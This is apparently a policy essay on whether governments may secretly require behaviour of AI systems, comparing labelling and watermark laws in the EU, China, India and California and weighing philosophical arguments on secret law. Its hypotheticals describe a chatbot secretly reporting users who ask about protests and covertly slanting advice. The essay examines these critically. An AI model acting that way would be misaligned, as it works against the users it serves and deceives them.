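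The Chinese measures require more notice to users than the European Code does. Companies must explain their labelling methods in the user agreement and prompt users to read the rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a user agreement would not be enough to notify users that a chatbot is an AI, but EU law requires less notice than this for a watermark.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, effective February 20. The amendments cover realistic AI-generated pictures, sound and video, but not plain text. A company whose tool makes such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the company's "computer resource", the system that made or altered the content. The company may not let anyone remove the identifier.

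Read narrowly, the Indian rule would let an image generator put the same identifier on every picture, so the identifier would work as a presence mark. A company could also give each picture its own number and record who requested it. The rules don't clearly prohibit either approach. They require companies to warn users that illegal use can lead to their identity being disclosed to a victim. This warning is useful, but it doesn't tell users what the identifier contains.

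California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect. The Act covers pictures, video and sound, but not text. The company must offer users the option of a visible label and must always add a hidden one that conveys the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

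Companies must give the public a free tool that reads these labels, but the tool may not reveal "personal provenance data", which includes device or service details that someone could reasonably link to a particular user. This protects users' privacy when strangers check their pictures. But a label could still contain personal data that the tool must hide, so users can't rely on the tool to confirm that a label doesn't identify them.

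The amendment also covers makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. These devices must add a hidden label by default but let users choose whether to include it. The label gives the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time of recording, but not a serial number. It would therefore show which model of phone took a picture, but not whose phone it was. The sensor fingerprint could still show whose phone it was, and the law doesn't require manufacturers to mention this fingerprint.

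| | Mark on plain text from a chatbot | Identifier the law requires | Does the law make the company explain the mark to its users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Invisible watermark, except on very short text | None | No, the Code only encourages it |
| China | Visible label | Company's name or code, and a number for the content | Yes, in the user agreement |
| India | None | Identifier for the system that made the content | Not specifically |
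| California | None | Unique identifier, with the system's name and version | Not specifically |

None of these laws requires the mark to contain the user's name or account number. But China and California require identifiers that a company could link to an account through its own records, and India's rule would allow one. Users would therefore also need to know what records the company keeps.

### A model ordered to report its users

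Marks are only one kind of required behaviour. Suppose a government orders a chatbot company to have its model flag anyone who asks for help organising a protest outside parliament, and to send the person's name and the conversation to the police. The model still helps, so nothing in its answers seems unusual.

The marking laws, including all of Article 50 of the EU AI Act, would not require a company to tell anyone that it secretly reports its users. Under Article 50, users would know that they were talking to a machine, and the model's longer answers would carry a watermark. The duty to disclose emotion recognition would not apply to typed text, because the Act defines emotion recognition systems by their use of biometric data.

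Data-protection law comes much closer to requiring disclosure. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must tell people why it uses their data and who receives it, and must tell them before using the data for any new purpose. Screening private conversations for the police is a new purpose, so by default the company must tell users about it.

A company might try to meet this duty with a vague sentence like those already in many privacy policies, such as "We share data with the authorities where the law requires it." Ordinary readers would learn that the police might receive their data, but not that a model was examining every conversation. The GDPR requires companies to give more detail about the reasoning behind decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could itself be such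 a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A flag that the police routinely acted on might count too, although the argument would be weaker if an employee genuinely reviewed each flag before reporting it.

The GDPR also doesn't count public authorities as "recipients" when they receive data for a particular inquiry. This exception should not cover the protest order, because the regulation's preamble says authorities' requests should be reasoned and occasional, and this order would apply to every user indefinitely.

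A bigger weakness is Article 23, which lets the EU or a member state restrict the duty to inform people when necessary and proportionate to prevent crime or protect security. People should normally be told about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose. A government could therefore combine the reporting order with a gag rule and argue that Article 23 permitted both.

However, the courts may not accept complete secrecy. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice considered French rules that made telecommunications companies automatically screen data about people's connections for signs of terrorism. It ruled that the authorities must publish general information about the screening. They must also notify anyone they identify for closer examination, once this would no longer endanger their work. A chatbot company isn't necessarily a telecommunications company,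 but the content of a conversation is more revealing than a record of connections, so users should have at least as strong a claim to notice. Since this duty falls on the authorities, users might learn about the screening from a government publication and not from the chatbot.

European consumer law might also require disclosure. The European Commission notes that this law bans misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics and applies alongside Article 50. A customer who paid for a "confidential" legal chatbot could reasonably argue that its reports to the police were a main characteristic. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot that was never advertised as confidential.

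California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as AI help with biological weapons or incidents that could kill more than 50 people. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but neither requirement covers an order to report protesters.

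The result might be different if the government wanted the names of users who asked about making a biological weapon. The company would probably treat the flagging as a safeguard and describe it in its published framework. It could still omit details to protect public safety or national security or to comply with another law, but it would normally have to explain what kind of information it had left out and why. So the law might make companies disclose the reporting that most people would find acceptable, but not the reporting of protesters.

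US federal procurement rules protect a different group, the agencies that buy AI. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models they buy to meet two "unbiased AI" principles. One bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 tells agencies to ask sellers for documents such as a usage policy and a model card, which summarises how a model works and performs. These rules would probably not expose the protest order, because it leaves the model's answers unchanged.

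In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchases for many agencies, proposed a contract clause that would require sellers to disclose whether they had configured an AI system to comply with rules other than the federal government's own. Federal buyers would learn about an order from China or California, but not about one from the federal government. The public would learn what sellers disclosed only if the agency published it.

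### What the regimes leave out

The table compares printer dots and American crash recorders with the EU's rules on AI marks and the UK's technical capability notices.

| | Printer dots | US crash recorders | EU marks on AI output | UK capability notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who requires the feature? | Governments, through informal arrangements | Nobody, since manufacturers install it voluntarily | A published law | A secret order under a published law |
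| Whom must the company inform? | Nobody, under any rule specific to the dots | The car's owner | Anyone who checks the content with a detector | Nobody, and it needs a minister's permission to do so |
| What does that person learn? | Nothing | What the recorder stores and who can read it | That AI made or altered the content | Nothing |
| When? | Never | On reading the manual | On using the detector | Only if the minister or a court allows disclosure |
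| Who can read or use the feature? | Anyone who knows the code, for some models | Anyone with the equipment and access to the car | The public for files, but often only approved users for text | The company, when it receives a warrant |

The car rule is the only one of the four that gives the product's own user a plain account of what the feature does and who else can use it. It is also the only one covering a feature that no government required. Governments required the other three features, and their users get a machine-readable mark, a general statute or no information.

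None of the laws tested here directly requires a company to tell its users that a government has required a certain behaviour, though the GDPR can have that effect when the behaviour involves personal data and no other law restricts the duty to inform. If a government secretly ordered companies to make every chatbot play down the health risks of a polluted river, the GDPR's duties to inform people would not apply, because the order would change the answers in the same way for everyone and use nobody's personal data. The answers would still carry their usual watermark, but it would not reveal the order. OpenAI's promise to disclose changes due to local laws is voluntary, and a gag rule could stop the company from keeping it.

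## When a secret requirement can be legitimate

A government may have a legal right to keep a requirement secret without being justified in doing so. People disagree mainly about whether the public must know everything about the requirement, only the rule behind it, or, in rare cases, nothing.

### Four positions

Some people accept complete secrecy when disclosure would defeat a narrow and serious purpose. *Logically Private Laws* (MacIntosh, 2018) defends laws that work only while they are unknown, because if they were disclosed, criminals would evade them and a misguided public would vote to repeal them. Elected representatives could supervise such laws in private. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller was more cautious. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* reads him as allowing secret enactments only in something like an emergency, and only if they don't regulate citizens' behaviour. His example was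 research into a new weapon.

Others would let officials hide a key or a technical detail, but never the rule itself. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, points out that hardly anyone objects to a sealed search warrant, but a secret law governing searches would be intolerable. Kerckhoffs similarly argued that a cipher's key should be secret but its design should not need to be.

A stricter view is that companies must also tell users about any required feature that affects them, since few people read statutes. OpenMedia took roughly this view of Canada's Bill C-22.

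The most restrictive position is that no third party should be able to require hidden behaviour in a general-purpose tool, even under a published law. Governments could still punish misuse, require visible labels or use warrants to demand existing records. Signal's threat to leave Canada over Bill C-22 comes close to this position.

### The publicity principle

The last three positions all owe something to Immanuel Kant. In 1795 he argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the rule behind it could not work if made public. He gave the example of a large state that plans to take over a small one. If it announced the plan, the small states would unite against it, and Kant took this need for secrecy as a sign of injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), a rule that passes this test may still be wrong, since a strong enough tyrant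 can announce almost any plan and still carry it out.

John Rawls wanted the rules of a just society to be public in a fuller sense, so that people know the rules, know that others know them, and can tell whether people generally follow them. He was writing about a society's basic institutions, so applying this to a watermark stretches his argument. But watermarks do fall short of this standard, because users who have read the rule about a mark still can't check what the mark contains.

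The philosopher David Luban pointed out that the result of Kant's test depends on how generally someone phrases the rule. The police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but the raid isn't unjust. They can announce that they sometimes raid suspected criminals without warning. But if the rule can be as broad as they like, "officials may do whatever protects the public" also passes, and that would permit nearly anything.

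Luban suggested asking why publicity would defeat the rule. Whether gangsters would hide from an announced raid has no bearing on whether the raid is just, but a rule is suspect if people would resist it for good moral reasons. MacIntosh's argument conflates these two reasons, and only the fear of evasion is a respectable excuse for secrecy.

MacIntosh would reply that the public can be wrong about its own interests, and he approves of a little-known pact among Canadian party leaders to keep the death penalty off Parliament's agenda. But the danger of telling the public seems exaggerated. Manes notes that Congress authorised both warrantless wiretapping and military trials for terrorism suspects after Americans learned of them. Torture is the main exception, and its exposure gives little reason to favour secrecy.

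On the problem of phrasing, Manes argues that governments can usually publish the limits of a power without revealing targets or tools. For a tracing mark, the law could state what the mark contains, whose output carries it, who may read it and for which crimes. The key and the names of suspects could stay secret.

### Kutz's case against secret law

In a 2009 article that Manes quotes, the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that secret law has a more basic problem than its bad effects. It undermines a government's right to rule, because a claim to rule is founded in law and has "aspirations beyond mere thuggish control". Skerker similarly argues in *A Two Level Account of Executive Authority* (2019) that law is a mere pretext for coercion if a government punishes people for breaking laws it has concealed.

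A defender of secret marking could answer that only the company has to obey the order, not users, and the company has read it. This answers Skerker's point fairly well but not Kutz's, because the government would still be using its power over users under a rule they can't see, debate or vote against.

A published rule can also be so obscure that hardly anybody knows about it. Nelson (2019) argues in *Secret Law Revisited* that obscure law isn't necessarily secret or objectionable, but that it can become both when the obscurity keeps citizens from getting information they need. A regulation that puts account numbers in private letters can harm people who don't know about it, unlike an obscure regulation on bridge bolts, and this is a good reason to require notice in the product itself.

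### Unmarked cars and deterrence

Unmarked police cars show how a public rule can be enforced with a secret detail. Drivers can read the speed limit on a sign, and they know that some police cars are unmarked. The police hide only which cars those are, and nobody needs that information to obey the law.

Concealment helps police catch offenders. *The use of marked vs unmarked road policing vehicles* (van Lamoen, 2026) compared 282 New Zealand police cars over 18 months. Per day of vehicle use, officers in unmarked SUVs recorded 43% more speeding offences than those in marked cars and nearly three times as many offences involving hand-held phones. This may be partly because drivers put their phones down when they see a marked car.

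Catching more offenders doesn't necessarily deter them. Research reviewed by van Lamoen found that a moving unmarked police car doesn't slow the traffic around it, but enforcement that drivers can't easily anticipate reduces speeding over a wider area. In one study, hidden enforcement worked best when police stopped offenders immediately, which makes sense because a driver who is stopped knows the police were watching.

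The economist Edward Lazear explained when hiding the details of enforcement should deter people. Suppose the police can watch one road in ten, speeding is worth $20 to a driver and the fine is $150. If the location is secret, the average fine for speeding is $15, so drivers speed everywhere. Announcing the location would at least stop them from speeding on that road. If the fine is $300, the average is $30, so keeping the location secret stops drivers from speeding on all ten roads.

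Real people don't always calculate like this. In *Ambiguity & Enforcement*, Calford and DeAngelo (2020) ran a laboratory game in which an enforcer divided monitoring between two risky options and could reveal either the division or only the total. When enforcers earned more by preventing violations, hiding the division made the other players take more risks than revealing it did. Fraudsters may behave differently from laboratory volunteers, but the result is a reason not to assume that secrecy deters.

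In both Lazear's argument and this game, people know that someone is watching. If drivers believed there were no police, they would expect no fine. A tracing feature that nobody knows about therefore can't deter anyone, and can only catch people who would have behaved differently if they had known.

MacIntosh argues that suspicion alone can make people comply, and mentions Russia and China, where people keep quiet because they aren't sure what they're allowed to say. But such suspicion also silences people who have done nothing wrong, and it works only because the secret has partly leaked.

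Catching careless criminals is still useful, and publicity would let some of them escape. Manes would accept this as a reason for secrecy only if the method were especially easy to evade, knowing the rule helped people evade it, and the evasion did more than make officials' work slightly harder. Printer dots probably fail this test, since police were still using them to trace pages years after newspapers had described them.

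### Whether narrow uses stay narrow

A defence of secrecy for one narrow purpose holds only if the purpose stays narrow. Police use of printer dots spread from forged money to railway tickets and threatening letters. Secret law has also grown in the United States. In *Coming to Terms with Secret Law*, Rudesill (2015) found a sharp rise in references in public statutes to classified documents that Congress uses to govern security programmes.

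MacIntosh replies that elected representatives can watch for such growth and that the public can become used to abuses it knows about. Both points are fair, but Manes describes a case in which oversight conducted in secret failed badly. From 2006, a secret court interpreted section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered obtaining records for terrorism investigations, as allowing the NSA to collect records of nearly all American telephone calls. By 2011 members of Congress could read this interpretation, but few did, and classification rules kept them from discussing it freely. Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the act's original sponsors, later said he would not have voted to renew it had he known how the court had interpreted it.

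A few senators tried to warn their colleagues, but could only offer vague hypothetical examples. In 2012 the Senate voted 54 to 37 against an amendment to require the government to disclose significant secret rulings. After Snowden revealed the programme, Congress passed similar measures with support from both parties, and an appeals court found the old programme illegal.

Courts can't easily substitute for public knowledge because someone has to bring a case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and researchers who brought it couldn't prove that anyone had intercepted their messages. A company that receives an order knows about it and can sue. Apple did so in Britain, and a tribunal later made the government confirm its notice. But a company's interests differ from its users', and it may prefer to comply quietly.

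Private oversight is better suited to checking individual uses of a public power. A judge can decide whether a particular suspect's case fits a published rule, but has no special authority to decide in private whether the rule should exist, because that is a political choice.

Secrecy can also weaken the courts when prosecutors use evidence from a secret method. *Law Enforcement Privilege* describes an American doctrine that lets police rely on the results of such a method while withholding from the defence how it works. The FBI went further with Stingrays, devices that imitate phone masts to locate mobile phones. Its agreements with local police included a promise to drop a prosecution if it would reveal information about the device. Courts can therefore convict someone who had no fair chance to challenge the method, and a guilty person can go free because the case was dropped to protect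 it.

### Whether users can go elsewhere

Buyers could refuse a Clipper phone, and most did. Notice works best when users have this kind of choice. A secret order takes the choice away, because customers who would pay more for an unmarked service can't tell which services are unmarked.

If a mandate covers every large AI company, telling users about it won't by itself restore their choice. They could still write by hand or run an open model on their own computers without the watermarking software. But serious criminals could do the same, so over time the mandate would mainly mark people with less reason to avoid it. Under such a mandate, continued use would be poor evidence of consent, and the law would need other protections, such as requiring a warrant to decode a mark.

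The argument for giving notice is that some people need the information to protect themselves. It shouldn't depend on a prediction that customers will leave, because nobody has yet measured how much more hiding a feature damages trust than announcing it does.

### What is different about AI models

A printer that adds tracking dots still prints the words its owner chose. An AI model may choose the words, advise on a divorce or act on someone's behalf, so a hidden instruction can make it work against the interests of the person it's supposed to help. Users can sometimes protect themselves from a mark in a text by not publishing it, but not from bad advice that they have no reason to doubt.

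Models also serve far more purposes than earlier tools. The banknote detector in a copier affects pictures of money and little else. A rule that a model must play down one subject could affect school essays, medical questions and newspaper articles, and the officials who wrote the rule may not have thought of any of these uses.

A company can also change a model after customers have paid for it, so officials could widen a secret requirement overnight, and users would have no old copy to compare with the new one. But an AI company can also switch off a required behaviour on the day an order expires. Strict time limits are therefore more realistic for AI than for printers, because nobody can remove the dots from the millions of printers already sold.

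Supporters of mandates can reply that the same traits make abuse more serious. A scammer can use a model to write thousands of fluent letters, and someone else might ask it for help making a biological weapon. This is a strong argument for mandates, and it probably justifies some that would be excessive for a printer, but it is a much weaker argument for secrecy. A published law can require a model to refuse dangerous requests, and only details such as a filter's exact triggers need to stay secret.

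A duty to report customers in secret also has a precedent. Banks in many countries must report suspicious transactions to the authorities and may not warn the customer. But these laws are public, so customers can learn that their bank may report them. An AI company could have a similar duty if the law were public too. Secretly making the model's advice worse is harder to defend, because the user may act on the advice and come to harm before any court has considered the case.

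### Account numbers in AI text

Suppose criminals are using a chatbot to write emails impersonating pensioners' banks. The government secretly orders the chatbot company, which has 100 million accounts, to hide a 32-bit account number in everything the model writes.

The mark would catch some careless criminals, but others would escape by rewriting the emails or using an open model. It would also produce errors. If it failed as often as WeaveMark does on unedited 200-token passages, police who tested 1,000 fraudulent emails of that length might get 110 wrong numbers. There are about 4.3 billion possible numbers, so if the wrong ones were random, about one in 43 would belong to a real account. Two or three innocent customers could come under suspicion, and they couldn't ask an expert to check the mark while it stayed secret.

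The table shows how supporters of each position would probably judge four versions of the order:

| Version | Secrecy for a narrow purpose | Public rule, secret key | Notice to users | No hidden mandates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret order that marks every user's text | Divided | No | No | No |
| Published law, but no notice in the product | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Published law and notice in the product | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
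| Published law that lets a judge secretly order a mark for one suspect | Yes | Yes | Only if the suspect is told later | No |

People who support secrecy for a narrow purpose would disagree about the original order. MacIntosh might accept it if it clearly left the public better off. Fuller's example gives it little support, because fraud is a permanent problem, not an emergency. The order is also broad, since it requires marking 100 million people's text to find a few criminals.

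People who insist on notifying users have a better argument than those who want only a public rule. The latter would be satisfied if parliament passed the order as a law without revealing the key. But a dissident who has never heard of the law might ask the model to write an anonymous leaflet, and it would take little effort to warn them with one sentence beside the text box. The sentence would also warn swindlers, but they can find out anyway once the law is public.

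Opponents of all hidden mandates would object that, even with the notice, a later government could use the same numbers to find the dissident. This is a serious objection to identity marks, but banning all hidden mandates would go too far, because it would also forbid the EU's requirement for an invisible presence mark, which identifies nobody.

A judge's order against one suspect is the best of the four versions. Everyone could know that the power existed, nearly everyone's text would stay unmarked, and the secrecy could end with the investigation. The company would still have to build the ability to mark any account, so an auditor would need to check how often the company used it. The police should also have to show the judge that they could not identify the swindler from ordinary records, such as payments and stored conversations.
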